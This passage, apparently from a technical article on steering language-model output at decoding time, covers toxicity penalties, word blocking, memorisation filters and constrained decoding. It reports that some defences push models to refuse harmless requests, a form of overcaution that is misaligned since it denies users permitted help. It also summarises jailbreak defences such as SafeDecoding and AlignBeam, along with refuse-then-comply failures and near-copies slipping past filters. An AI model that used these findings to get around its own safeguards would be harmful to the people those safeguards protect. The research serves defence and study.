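The method multiplies a token's probability by e^(λΔ) if Δ is negative and leaves it unchanged otherwise, then renormalises all the probabilities. This decay function subtracts a soft penalty of λ·|Δ| from the token's logit. Suppose the invitation raises the probability of "idiot" from 0.40 to 0.44, so Δ = −0.04. The penalty is then 2 with λ = 50 and 0.4 with λ = 10. To suppress several kinds of text at once, the method computes Δ for each kind and uses the most negative value.

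Schick and colleagues considered setting the probability of suspect words to zero, but rejected this because it makes perplexity, their measure of quality, impossible to use. Perplexity is e raised to the average value of −ln P over the tokens of a reference text, so a single token with zero probability makes it infinite. They also stopped the multiplier from falling below 0.01, which limits the penalty to 4.6.

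Self-debiasing was tested on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,225 sentence openings from Gehman and colleagues' collection, chosen because they lead many models to produce toxic text. It worked clearly better than a word list against harms expressed in ordinary words, such as threats. Blocking 403 listed words reduced the share of continuations that an automatic classifier marked as threats only from 16.2% to 15.4%, while self-debiasing at λ = 10 reduced it to 11.3%. The two methods were about equal on toxicity in general, which fell from 61.1% to 44.5% with blocking and 45.7% with self-debiasing.

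The decay function penalises rare words too weakly, because it uses the difference between two probabilities and not their ratio. If the invitation raises a slur from 0.001 to 0.005, the word has become five times as likely, but Δ is only −0.004. Even at λ = 100 the penalty is 0.4, which cuts the slur's odds by a third. Over a long response, the risk from such words can become substantial.

Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, kept the decay function from self-debiasing but replaced the prompt inviting toxic text with a second copy of GPT-2, which they had trained further on toxic web pages. On the same openings, this lowered the share of toxic continuations from 38.9% to 29.5%, compared with the 31.7% they measured for self-debiasing. Further training on clean pages lowered the share to 11.2%, and adding the penalty to that model lowered it to 5.8%.

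### Comparing an expert with an anti-expert

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two extra models. They trained an "expert" on harmless online comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones, then added the difference between their logits to those of the main model:

z′ = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z⁺ comes from the expert, z⁻ from the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. In terms of probabilities, each token's weight becomes P·(P⁺/P⁻)^α, which is exponential reweighting with ln(P⁺/P⁻) as the score and 1/α as β. This method handles the rare slur better than the decay function does. If the anti-expert gives the slur a probability of 0.005 and the expert gives it 0.001, setting α = 2 cuts its weight by a factor of 25, however rare the word is.

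The formula can also raise the probability of a token that makes no sense in context. Liu and colleagues prevent this by first applying top-p to the main model, then using the extra models to adjust only the tokens that remain.

The DExperts experiments used α = 2 and generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless sentence openings. With plain GPT-2, at least one of the 25 was toxic for 52% of the openings, compared with 13% for DExperts. Generating text with the expert alone gave 46%, so the improvement came mostly from the contrast between the expert and the anti-expert. Using the anti-expert without a separate expert gave 19%, but the text was much less fluent.

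About 650 toxic comments were enough to train the extra models for a substantial improvement, and the training took about three minutes on one graphics processor. Liu and colleagues also steered a small version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which at the time returned log probabilities for the 100 most likely tokens. The API now returns at most 20, and none for reasoning models, so a developer would usually need an open model.

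### Using word statistics instead of a second model

Running extra models at every step takes time and memory. SWAI, a method by An and colleagues, instead uses a fixed table of token scores computed in advance. Each score is the difference between the token's log-odds of occurring in texts with the desired quality and in texts without it, divided by the estimated statistical error of that difference. The division prevents a rare word from getting a high score because of a few chance occurrences.

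At each step SWAI takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds a constant, usually 1.5, to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. Since only the gaps between logits matter, this has the same effect as penalising every other token by 1.5. It multiplies the odds of choosing a favoured token over the rest by about 4.5.

An and colleagues checked that the table was responsible for the effect. When they asked for elementary English, 92% of the texts met the target, but only 10% did when they swapped in the table for advanced English. The table can therefore steer a model, but towards whatever distinguishes the two collections, which may not be the quality the developer intended.

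In their toxicity table, for example, many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens are swearwords, insults or sexual terms, but the rest are mostly punctuation and everyday words, including "you", "her", "woman", "women" and "black". The most typical non-toxic tokens include "the", "government" and "percent". A developer who used these scores to suppress toxic text would also push the model away from writing about women and Black people, and towards the style of a news report.

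An and colleagues tested whether each method could produce both toxic and non-toxic text on request, so they counted a failure to produce toxic text as an error. The model that received only a written instruction scored badly because it produced toxic text in only 0.5% of the cases that called for it. SWAI did so in 38%, which raised its score. But when the target was non-toxic, the instruction alone produced no toxic text, so SWAI could not have improved on it in the part of the test that matters for safety. The published accuracies, 50% for the instruction and 78% for SWAI, are also not directly comparable, because they imply different proportions of toxic requests, about a half and a third. The test shows that SWAI can control toxicity in both directions, but not that it suppresses toxicity better than an instruction does.

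### How size trades against fluency

Schick and colleagues' results show how the side effects of a penalty grow. The second column averages six kinds of unwanted text, including threats, profanity and attacks on identity. The third gives perplexity (lower is better) on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

| Setting | Unwanted continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| λ = 10 | 28.8% | 17.6 |
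| λ = 50 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| λ = 100 | 17.6% | 21.4 |

The first step removed 10.6 percentage points of unwanted text and raised perplexity by only 0.1. Going from 50 to 100 removed another 3.2 points and raised perplexity by 2.2. The KL formula predicts this pattern, in which each further reduction raises perplexity more than the last.

Perplexity may exaggerate the damage, however. Perplexity on Wikipedia rises whenever the penalty lowers the probability of the word an article used, even if the model's alternative would have read just as well. Schick and colleagues asked people to judge continuations of 100 of the openings, written with and without the strongest penalty. The judges called 87% of the continuations fluent with the penalty and 83% without it, and found toxicity in 20% with the penalty and 39% without it.

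Liu and colleagues found a similar curve for DExperts. At α = 2, the generated text's perplexity under a larger model rose from 25 to 32, though human judges rated it as fluent as the original. To make text more positive or negative in tone, they went no higher than α = 3.2, because beyond that fluency fell faster than control improved.

A penalty that is too large can work less well than a smaller one. In An and colleagues' reading-level test, a constant of 1.0 produced the right level in 65% of texts and 1.5 did so in 85%, but accuracy fell at 2.0 and 2.5. They attribute this drop to the model choosing typical words that did not fit the context. The constants from these three methods are not interchangeable, because λ multiplies a difference in probability, α multiplies a difference in logits, and SWAI's constant is applied directly to the logit. A developer has to try several values on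 the actual task, starting low, and stop where further increases damage the text more than they reduce the harm.

All of these experiments used small or old models, most of them trained only to continue text. A current assistant rarely writes insults unprompted, so the penalty would have less to remove in ordinary use.

### Correcting only the first few tokens

At 0.26 nats a step, a penalty adds up to 26 nats over 100 tokens but less than 1 nat over three. Penalising only the first three tokens may be enough to prevent some harms. When a user asks for dangerous instructions, for example, the model usually starts by either refusing or complying, and the rest of the response follows from that start.

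Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, used this to defend models against jailbreaks, prompts that someone has written to get around a model's safety training. They noticed that even when a jailbreak succeeds, words that begin a refusal remain among the likeliest first tokens. So they trained a copy of the model to refuse 36 harmful requests, and combined the copy with the original for the first two tokens only:

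P_new = P + α(P_expert − P)

They set α to 3 and considered only tokens that both models ranked highly. The formula changes little on a harmless request because the two models mostly agree, but they differ sharply on a harmful one. For example, if the original gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 and the expert gives it 0.10, the new value is 0.90 + 3(0.10 − 0.90) = −1.5. If "Sorry" has 0.05 in the original and 0.80 in the expert, its new value is 2.3, so the model starts with "Sorry".

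A negative value can't be a probability, so "Sure" can't be chosen. With α = 3, this happens to any token that the expert gives less than two-thirds of its original probability. At these two positions, SafeDecoding therefore often amounts to a hard block, even though it looks like a gentle mixture of two models.

The method worked well on the models of its time. Across six kinds of jailbreak, the success rate against Vicuna-7B fell from 40–100% to 0–9%. Scores on a general test of helpfulness fell by 1% for Vicuna and 5% for Llama 2, and generation took 7% longer for Vicuna and 3% longer for Llama 2.

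Some responses counted as safe may still be harmful. Xu and colleagues report that in 31 of 250 responses the model first refused and then complied. They call such cases rare, but they make up 12% of the responses. The success rate would miss them because it counts any response with a refusal phrase as safe. GPT-4's ratings of the harmfulness of whole responses also improved greatly, so the gain is unlikely to come mostly from this flaw in the success rate.

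*TrajGuard* (2026) lists several later defences that also train a safety model and use it to reweight the original model's choices. When the two models' predictions differ greatly, which is when the defence matters most, they share few likely tokens, and the expert's refusal may drop off the shared list of candidates. *SafeThinker* (2026) therefore measures how similar the two distributions are and uses only the expert's when they are too far apart.

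Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do without the expert in *DSCD*. They read a next-token distribution from each of the model's intermediate layers and penalise tokens favoured by the layers they associate with toxic output. Against one kind of jailbreak on Llama 2, this lowered the success rate from 18% to 10%, while SafeDecoding lowered it to 4% with slightly less fluent text. SafeDecoding's extra safety seems to come with more refusals. If Dong and colleagues count refusals as Xu and colleagues did, Llama 2 answered 94% of a set of ordinary instructions without a defence, 92% with DSCD and 78% with SafeDecoding.

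The most direct test of how many tokens matter comes from Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026). Their method, AlignBeam, is for models that have lost some of their safety training through further training in a field such as medicine or finance. A small, well-behaved model helps to choose the first few tokens, and the specialist then continues alone. At each of these early steps, AlignBeam averages the two models' probabilities:

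P_new = α·P_safe + (1 − α)·P_specialist

The two models can have different vocabularies, because the program converts the safe model's 50 most likely tokens to text and looks up each piece in the specialist's vocabulary. By default, α is 0.5 and the mixing lasts for six tokens. The program generates three candidate responses, and another small model picks the safest.

Chawla and colleagues varied the number of mixed tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, a base model without safety training. On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, the model alone refused 17.5% of the requests. Generating several candidates without any further mixing raised the refusal rate to 30.4%. Mixing three tokens raised it to 92.7%, and mixing more than six added only about four points on a combined set of harmful requests.

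When Chawla and colleagues used an even simpler method, forcing a fixed opening on every response, the model refused 97.7% of the AdvBench requests. That was slightly more than with AlignBeam's default settings, and refusals of harmless requests were also only slightly higher. Again, setting the direction of the first few words seems to matter most, and the elaborate mixing adds little on this test.

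Mixing for three tokens is not always enough. When the mixing stopped after six tokens, a mathematics model refused and then complied, much like SafeDecoding's 31 responses, and Chawla and colleagues had to extend it to 20. AlignBeam also passes on the safe model's excessive caution. Llama's refusals rose from 11% to 22% on one set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and from 6% to 40% on another test of exaggerated caution. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) object in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* that existing decoding methods often change responses that were already safe. AlignBeam is also slow. With three candidates it takes about five times as long as normal generation, and with one it takes twice as long.

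Acting early helps least when the harm comes later in the response. On WildJailbreak, a set of more elaborate requests, AlignBeam raised the average refusal rate across five models only from 19.5% to 21%. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results from correcting the opening tokens in systems where a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. This method remained effective in tests where the attacker knew about the defence. But its larger model still influences the later tokens, while AlignBeam leaves them entirely to the specialist.

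Applying the penalty only to the first few tokens works well when the safe response is a refusal. It does not help prevent a slur on the second page of a story, where the opening was harmless and the model had no reason to refuse. To prevent that, the developer has to apply the penalty throughout the response and accept its side effects at every step where the word is likely.

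## Where the removed probability goes: synonyms, fragments and paraphrase

The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so any probability that a penalty or block takes from one token goes to others. Some of those tokens are harmless, and some mean the same as the unwanted one. Developers can use simple algebra to calculate how much each token gains at the step where they intervene, but they need experiments to find out what the model writes afterwards, which may still express the suppressed meaning another way.

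### The split at a single step

Take two tokens, u and v, that the developer leaves alone. Their logits stay as they were, and the softmax divides both exponentials by the same total, which cancels when one new probability is divided by the other:

Q(u)/Q(v) = exp(z(u)) / exp(z(v)) = P(u)/P(v)

Penalizing or blocking a token doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of any two untouched tokens, whatever the size of the penalty. The probabilities of all untouched tokens therefore grow by the same factor.

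Let b be the total probability of the tokens on the developer's list before the change, and b′ their total afterwards. The untouched tokens go from 1 − b to 1 − b′, so each grows by a factor of (1 − b′)/(1 − b). Now let s be the total probability of the synonyms that the developer left off the list. They gain

s·(1 − b′)/(1 − b) − s = (b − b′) · s/(1 − b)

The intervention removes probability b − b′ from the listed word, so the synonyms receive the fraction s/(1 − b) of it. That fraction doesn't depend on the size of the penalty, but a larger penalty removes more probability and therefore adds more to the synonyms.

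In the six-token example, "idiot" has a probability of 0.40, and "moron" and "fool" together have 0.30, which is half of the remaining 0.60. Blocking "idiot" therefore moves half of its probability, 0.20, to the other two insults, and the total probability of an insult falls only from 0.70 to 0.50. A penalty of 2 removes 0.317 from "idiot" and moves 0.159 of it to the other two, which leaves the total at 0.54.

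Greedy decoding does worse, because with "idiot" blocked the most likely token is "moron", so the model still writes an insult every time. Top-k sampling can make the block more effective if the system applies the block first, because removing one token lets another into the shortlist. With k = 2 and no block, the model can choose only "idiot" or "moron". If the developer blocks "idiot", "person" replaces it, and the chance of an insult falls from 100% to 0.20/0.35, or 57%.

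The share also depends on the context, and a short list achieves least where an insult is most likely. After the words "You complete and utter", nearly every likely continuation is an insult. If "idiot" has a probability of 0.40 there and other insults have 0.58, the other insults receive 0.58/0.60, or 97%, of whatever probability the developer removes from "idiot". Blocking "idiot" lowers the total probability of an insult only from 0.98 to 0.97.

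### Penalising the synonyms as well

The remedy at this step is a longer list. The table shows the total probability of an insult in the six-token example and the KL divergence from the original distribution.

| Words treated | Total after a block | KL cost in nats | Total after a penalty of 2 | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| idiot, moron | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
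| idiot, moron, fool | 0 | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

A penalty of 2 on all three insults lowers their total probability to 0.24 and changes the model slightly less than blocking "idiot" alone, which leaves the total at 0.50. A penalty of only 0.85 on all three is enough to reach 0.50, and it changes the model by 0.09 nats, compared with 0.51 for blocking "idiot". This follows from Dymetman's proof that, if the score counts every insult, an equal penalty on every insult is the smallest change that achieves a given reduction.

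With greedy decoding, a penalty of just over 0.98 on all three words is enough to produce "person". Penalizing "idiot" alone cannot do this, however large the penalty, because "moron" is the next most likely token.

Adding a word to the list also suppresses its harmless uses. "Fool", for example, can be a verb, a character in *King Lear* or part of "April Fool". For these uses, as for the title of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, a soft penalty is better than a block.

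Developers who run an open model can estimate how much their list misses. They let the model write without penalties or blocking, stop wherever a listed word is likely, and add up the probabilities of the listed words (b) and of the unlisted words that would be just as harmful (s). Blocking the listed words would raise the probability of the unlisted ones to s/(1 − b). If this value is large at many of these points, adding the missing words will help more than raising the penalty on the words already listed.

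### Luce's axiom and the two buses

Psychologists and economists have studied the same arithmetic in people's choices. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed, as an axiom, that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. Any rule that gives each option a positive weight and divides it by the total satisfies this axiom, and if every option has some chance of being chosen, only such rules do. The softmax is one of them. A hard block removes an option, so the odds between the remaining tokens stay the same. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that Luce's rule is equivalent to the multinomial logit, which economists use widely.

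The axiom describes people badly when two options are near-duplicates. The standard example appears in a lecture by Bierlaire, *Nested logit models*. Commuters choose between a car and a bus that take equally long, and half of them drive. If the model treats red buses and blue buses as separate options, the car's predicted share falls to a third, although the colour of a bus gives nobody a reason to stop driving. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, shows that in general, if the odds of driving were r to 1, the axiom lowers the car's predicted share from r/(1 + r) to r/(r + 2). The usual remedy is a nested model, which groups similar options, as if commuters first chose between car and bus and only then chose a colour.

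Blocking a word is the same problem in reverse. Suppose half the commuters drive, a quarter take red buses and a quarter take blue ones. If the company withdraws the red buses, nearly all their passengers would switch to blue ones. Luce's rule instead predicts that two-thirds of them would drive, because drivers make up two-thirds of the remaining commuters.

A person determined to insult someone behaves like the bus passengers. If "idiot" is forbidden, that person writes "moron" instead, and the total probability of an insult stays at 0.70. When a mask blocks "idiot" in a language model, the probabilities follow Luce's rule, because the program applies the mask after the model has computed its logits, and the other logits don't change. The total probability of an insult therefore falls to 0.50, and half of the probability removed from "idiot" goes to "person", "friend" and "colleague".

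A model usually commits to an insult several tokens before it writes the insulting word. Once it has written "You complete and utter", an insult will follow, and blocking a word only changes which one. Over several tokens, a mask can therefore shift much more probability to other insults than the arithmetic for one step suggests.

### What happens after the next word

The fixed ratios hold only for one step and one preceding text. Once a different token is in place, the model computes every later logit from a different text. To include what follows, let h(v) be the probability that the finished response is insulting if the next token is v. The probability of an insulting response is then

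Σᵥ Q(v)·h(v)

Blocking "idiot" at this step changes Q but not h. Suppose h is 1 for the three insults and 0.2 for the neutral words, because the model sometimes goes on to write phrases like "person without a brain". Before the block, the probability of an insulting response is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.76. With "idiot" blocked, it is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.60. The block therefore lowers the probability of an insulting response by 0.16, which is less than the 0.20 drop in the probability of an insulting word.

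If the user has asked for an insult, h might be 0.8 for the neutral words. The same block then lowers the probability of an insulting response from 0.94 to 0.90. Blocking all three insults would still leave it at 0.80, because the model can use a longer phrase to insult. A complete list of synonyms therefore prevents the insult at one step but can't lower the probability for the whole response below h.

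The value of h depends on the model, the request and the kind of harm, and no formula gives it. The results already described suggest that it can be high. In Schick and colleagues' test, blocking 403 listed words barely reduced the share of threats, because a threat can be made without any particular word. Four other experiments show in more detail what comes back, and in what form.

### Forbidden words in translation

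Translation is a hard test for word suppression because the source sentence fixes the meaning the model must express. In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) had a model translate English sentences into Czech, then forbade words from that first translation and had the model try again. They compared a soft penalty with a filter that discards candidate translations containing a forbidden word. They also trained a model to avoid a list of words supplied with each sentence.

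In one task, they forbade every content word of the first translation to produce a paraphrase. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, comparing each sentence with up to 1,000 human versions. The table shows the version of the penalty that applies only when a token would complete a forbidden word.

| Penalty | Forbidden words that still appeared | BLEU |
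|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 46.5 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 46.0 |
| 1 | 62% | 42.6 |
| 2 | 46% | 35.5 |
| 3 | 30% | 26.8 |

A penalty of 3 divides a word's odds by 20, yet almost a third of the forbidden words still appeared. Evidently, either the model gave these words such high odds that a twentieth was still enough, or every alternative made the whole sentence less likely. The low scores show that the model replaced many of the other forbidden words with something that human translators rarely wrote.

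At one setting of its adjustable tolerance, the filter let a forbidden word through only if the model gave it a probability of at least about 82%. It left about as many forbidden words as a penalty of 3 did, and its BLEU score was 33.9. Jon and colleagues judge the two methods similar overall, which fits the algebra, since both redistribute probability in the same proportions.

The damage was much smaller when good alternatives existed. In another task, Jon and colleagues forbade only words that were missing from a human translation of the sentence. A penalty of 3 then raised BLEU from 46.5 to 49.4. Part of that gain comes from using the human translation to choose the forbidden words. Still, the contrast between the tasks suggests that quality suffers mainly when the developer forbids the right word.

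For the trained model only, they measured how often a forbidden word returned in another grammatical form. 9% of the forbidden words appeared exactly as listed, but 34% appeared when every word was reduced to its dictionary form, so exact matching missed a quarter of the forbidden words, which had come back with a different ending. In one sentence with eight forbidden words, four returned in another inflection and a fifth in an alternative spelling, "diskuzi" for "diskusi". In another sentence, the model put a quotation mark in front of the forbidden word, which changed how the tokenizer split it, so the word no longer matched the list.

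To close this gap, they retrained the model with word stems in place of full words. The difference between the two counts shrank from 25 percentage points to 17, which they describe as an improvement. But the retrained model was slightly worse at suppression, because the share of words that appeared exactly as listed rose to 22% and the share that appeared in any form rose to 39%.

Czech has many more word endings than English, so an English list would lose fewer words this way. But even the 34% figure leaves out synonyms. When the model could not use "bodyguard", which Czech borrows from English, it wrote "osobní strážce", or "personal guard". A translator would count that as a good paraphrase, but a developer trying to suppress the sentence's meaning would have failed, even though the output contains no blocked words.

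### Banned names that return as fragments

In translation, suppressed words were often replaced by closely related words or synonyms. *A balloon effect* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports a stranger pattern in subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up a preference that the output never mentions. The paper tests one defence, which is to forbid the tokens that carry the preference.

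The researchers gave two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, instructions such as "You love ravens" and then asked them to continue a list and output nothing else. The list contained numbers or items in one of five other formats without words. The instructions covered 16 traits, eight rare animals and eight emotions. A control model answered the same requests under the same bans, but without the instruction.

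In one experiment they masked every digit, so the model could no longer write numbers, and the animal's name began to appear in the list. For the snail, the name made up 1.9% of all items. When they banned the name, fragments such as "snai" replaced it and made up 2.6%. When they also banned the first three letters, the model wrote items like "snill" and "snoo", which share only "sn" with the name. These two-letter fragments made up 2.4%.

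Across the groups of rare animals, fragments typically replaced between 57% and 137% of the lost names. A figure above 100% means the fragments were more common than the name had been. The typical share for words with a related meaning was 0%, and it never exceeded 2%.

This is consistent with the fixed ratios, which Kim and Choi also state for any given preceding text. Under those ratios, removed probability goes to whatever was already likely, whether or not it is a synonym. In a list nearly full of one animal's name, pieces of that name were probably more likely than the names of similar animals.

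There were exceptions. Llama sometimes wrote "tangerine" and "coral" when its trait was a love of orange, and "harmony" and "serenity" when its trait was calmness, though the effect was weak. The snail model occasionally switched to Chinese and described the animal as spiral, slow and soft, a paraphrase that a list of English words would never catch.

In a second experiment, Kim and Choi kept the format intact and looked for a character that the model with the trait wrote unusually often in one position, such as an 8 as the second digit. They banned it there, generated new lists and looked again. A new unusual pattern appeared in 102 of 192 combinations of trait, format and model, and in none of 24 runs that compared neutral instructions. Most of the earliest patterns were common to many traits, so the count partly reflects the general effect of a trait instruction.

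Some of these new patterns come from renormalisation alone. Suppose the model with the trait gives the digit 8 a probability of 0.30 and the control gives it 0.20, while both give 3 a probability of 0.10. Banning 8 raises the probability of 3 to 0.10/0.70 = 0.143 in the model with the trait and to 0.10/0.80 = 0.125 in the control. The models now differ on 3, even though the ban did not change either model's logit for it.

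Kim and Choi calculated that this kind of rescaling could explain 56% of the size of the later patterns for numbers, but only 12% to 13% for hexadecimal codes and strings of DNA letters. They attribute the rest to the changed text, because each replaced character alters what the model writes next. Calculating a ban's effect at a single step can therefore miss most of its effect on a whole response.

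Bans worked better on models that had acquired the trait through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had mainly raised the probability of the first fragment of the animal's name, so banning that fragment was enough to suppress the name. In models that had been given the trait by an instruction, the trait's internal representation kept almost the same direction under every ban. Changing the activations targeted that representation more directly. When Kim and Choi replaced the output of 16 attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text), the share of answers naming the raven fell from 9.2% to 1.3%.

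Banned insults are unlikely to come back mainly as misspellings, because in ordinary prose some real word is nearly always more likely than a fragment. Forbidding digits in a list of numbers is different because it leaves the model with no sensible way to continue. The study is better evidence that a ban can change how a tendency shows up without removing it.

### Whether a reader can still guess the word

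The party game Taboo directly tests whether a meaning survives when words are forbidden. A player describes a target word without using five forbidden words closely associated with it, and the others try to guess the target. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play the game with 194 Italian cards. A correct guess shows that the meaning got through, which is a success in the game but a failure for a developer who wants to suppress that meaning.

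They compared four ways of keeping the forbidden words out: a written instruction, a mask on every token that shared a stem with a forbidden word, backtracking whenever the model completed a forbidden word, and feature steering, which shifts the model's activations away from components associated with the forbidden words. The table gives the results for descriptions by Gemma 3 4B. The last two columns show how often the target's first token was among the ten most likely guesses of Gemma and of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, respectively.

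| Method | Kept the rules | Gemma's guesses | gpt-oss's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0% | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Instruction | 91.2% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Mask | 98.5% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Backtracking | 96.4% | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| Feature steering | 55.7% | 21.1% | 5.7% |

The mask removed every forbidden word, and the remaining failures were descriptions that contained the target itself. Gemma still guessed about 70% as many targets as it did without restriction, and gpt-oss about 80%. With the instruction, a few forbidden words got through and the number of targets guessed fell by more than half. Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking pushes a model towards precise paraphrases, while an instruction makes it cautious and vague. Timing may also matter, because an instruction affects the logits from the start, while a mask changes them only after the model has computed them.

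People, like gpt-oss, identified the most targets from descriptions written under blocking and the fewest from those written under an instruction. They identified 38% of the targets when the descriptions were written under a mask or backtracking, 31% under feature steering and 23% under an instruction. These percentages match 24 correct guesses out of 63, 9 out of 29 and 15 out of 64, so the differences could be due to chance. Candussio and colleagues don't report how well people did with unrestricted descriptions, so the human results can't show how much meaning each method removed.

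With five words related to an idea blocked, gpt-oss's clearest workaround was to name the idea using the target word, which the instructions did not explicitly forbid. With reasoning on, it used the target word in 4% of unrestricted descriptions, 8% under the mask and 12% under backtracking. With reasoning off, the rate rose from 13% to 17.5% under either method.

About 6% of the descriptions written under a mask or backtracking also switched out of Italian, usually into English, French or Spanish. Under feature steering 45% switched, and under an instruction none did. A word list in one language doesn't cover translations of its words, so developers of multilingual systems need to check for language switching.

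Some descriptions were wrong, so fewer correct guesses do not always mean that suppression succeeded. Under a mask or backtracking, Gemma described semolina as a small, often salty drop of liquid, like a tear. The evaluators marked 25 of 160 descriptions as inappropriate in this way. The stem mask could also remove far more than intended. One card listed the phrase "per la miseria", which contains the Italian words for "for" and "the", and the program blocked 2,171 tokens as a result.

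The mask enforced the rules best, and it preserved more of the meaning than a plain request did. Counting forbidden words would have measured only how well the rules were followed, not how much meaning was preserved. The test covers one language and two fairly small models, and it involves harmless text such as a description of a carpenter, so the results may not carry over to insults.

### Copies with small changes

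A developer may also want to suppress whole passages that a model has memorised, such as copyrighted text or private records. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces a hard block for such passages, called MemFree. Newer copyright defences exist, but MemFree is a clear example of the limits of exact matching.

At each step, MemFree checks whether the next token would complete a run of ten tokens that occurs in the training data. If so, it blocks that token and the model picks another. To make the check fast, Ippolito and colleagues stored the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored item but occasionally reports one that was never stored. They included only runs that occurred at least ten times, which reduced 800 gigabytes of training text to a filter of 1.6 gigabytes.

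MemFree prevented almost all exact copying. When given openings from its training data, the 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo, an open model, reproduced more than 12,000 passages word for word without MemFree and four with it. Those four were too rare to be in the filter.

The text also became less similar to the originals, but near-copies remained. One changed token in every ten is enough to satisfy the rule, so a 50-token passage can pass with about five changes. Most passages needed fewer than five. The models misspelled a word, altered punctuation or spacing, or wrote "&" instead of "and". A reader would hardly notice these changes, and the information would be the same.

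Ippolito and colleagues found similar near-copies in the output of GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant with a filter that blocked long matches with public code. The near-copies passed the filter because they had changed capitals, small errors and different spacing, though nobody had asked Copilot to disguise them. Users can also ask for suppressed content to be reworded, so tests with ordinary requests understate what a filter lets through.

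To count near-copies, they treated any text with a BLEU score above 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, as substantially copied. When the model had no defence, this definition found up to twice as many memorised passages as exact matching did. They warn that the threshold may miss some copies and flag text that a person would not consider copied.

A stricter filter would catch more near-copies, but MemFree already blocks some text that has no good paraphrase. In a set of US legislation summaries, 89% of the references contained at least one run of tokens that the filter would block, often the official name of a law. The filter can therefore introduce an error into an accurate summary, because a model that is blocked from writing "Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974" in full has to get the name slightly wrong.

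## Constrained decoding: holding the whole output to a rule

MemFree checks only the last ten tokens, and most word lists check fewer. Constrained decoding makes the whole output follow a rule. The rule may require valid JSON, allow only a few approved replies, or exclude every text that contains a listed insult. A program blocks tokens at each step to guarantee that the finished text obeys the rule. But blocking also changes how the model chooses among the valid texts, and can favour the kind of text the developer wanted to suppress.

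### From a rule to a mask

A developer can express the simplest rules as a finite automaton, a set of states joined by arrows. Each arrow is labeled with the characters that move the automaton from one state to another, and some states count as valid endings. For example, a rule might require the output to be a three-digit binary string with exactly one 1. The only valid outputs are 001, 010 and 100, and the states need to record only how many digits the model has written and whether one of them was a 1.

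At each step, the program checks every token in the vocabulary by following the arrows for its characters from the current state. If a valid ending is still reachable from there, the program leaves the token's logit unchanged. Otherwise it blocks the token. After the model writes 1, the program blocks any further 1. After 00, it blocks 0, because 001 is the only valid output still possible.

A finite automaton can't check JSON, because JSON's brackets can nest to any depth. For such formats, developers write a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building larger pieces of text from smaller ones, and the program keeps a stack of the brackets still open. In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove that two grammars describing the same set of outputs always give the same masks. If the program keeps every possible analysis of the text, however, the work per token can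 be constant for one grammar and grow with the square of the text's length for an equivalent one. A developer with a slow grammar can therefore rewrite it as an equivalent one without changing what the model writes.

Widely used programs for constrained decoding ignore the limit on a response's length. As Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, a model can keep opening brackets, each one valid, until it runs out of tokens and leaves a broken file. Their remedy also works backwards from the last available token. It finds the states from which the model can still finish within the limit and blocks every token that leads outside them. A rule that only forbids words doesn't have this problem, because a text without those words is valid wherever it stops.

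### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

The same program can enforce a list of forbidden outputs or a list of permitted ones. With a forbidden list, the model can still write any insult the developer left out. A permitted list blocks insults in every spelling and language, but it also blocks any harmless reply the developer left out.

Permitted lists suit short outputs with few correct values, such as a category, a product name or a choice of tool, but they can't cover an essay. A JSON schema often fixes the names of the fields but lets some of them hold any text, so output that follows the schema can still contain an insult.

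A program can also build a permitted list while the model writes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for computer code in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*. An ordinary grammar for database queries accepts any name where a column name belongs, and in one test all 90 queries named a column that didn't exist. Their program allows only the columns in the database, and in other kinds of code it adds each new name as soon as the model declares it. This prevents all invented names, but it produces 10.6% to 17.8% less text per second than XGrammar, a standard program for constrained decoding. Only the names are guaranteed, so a query can still retrieve the wrong data.

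### Why masking is not the model's own distribution

Suppose a model picks 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step, so that each of the eight three-digit strings has a probability of 1/8. A developer who requires exactly one 1 would expect the three valid strings to stay equally likely, at 1/3 each. This is conditioning, which discards the invalid outputs and rescales the rest:

P(text | valid) = P(text) / P(valid)

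Masking gives a different result. Both digits are allowed at the first step, so the model writes 1 half the time, and the mask then forces it to complete the string as 100. The other half of the time, the model writes 0 and the output is one of the two remaining strings.

| Output | Model alone | Masked step by step | Conditioned on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
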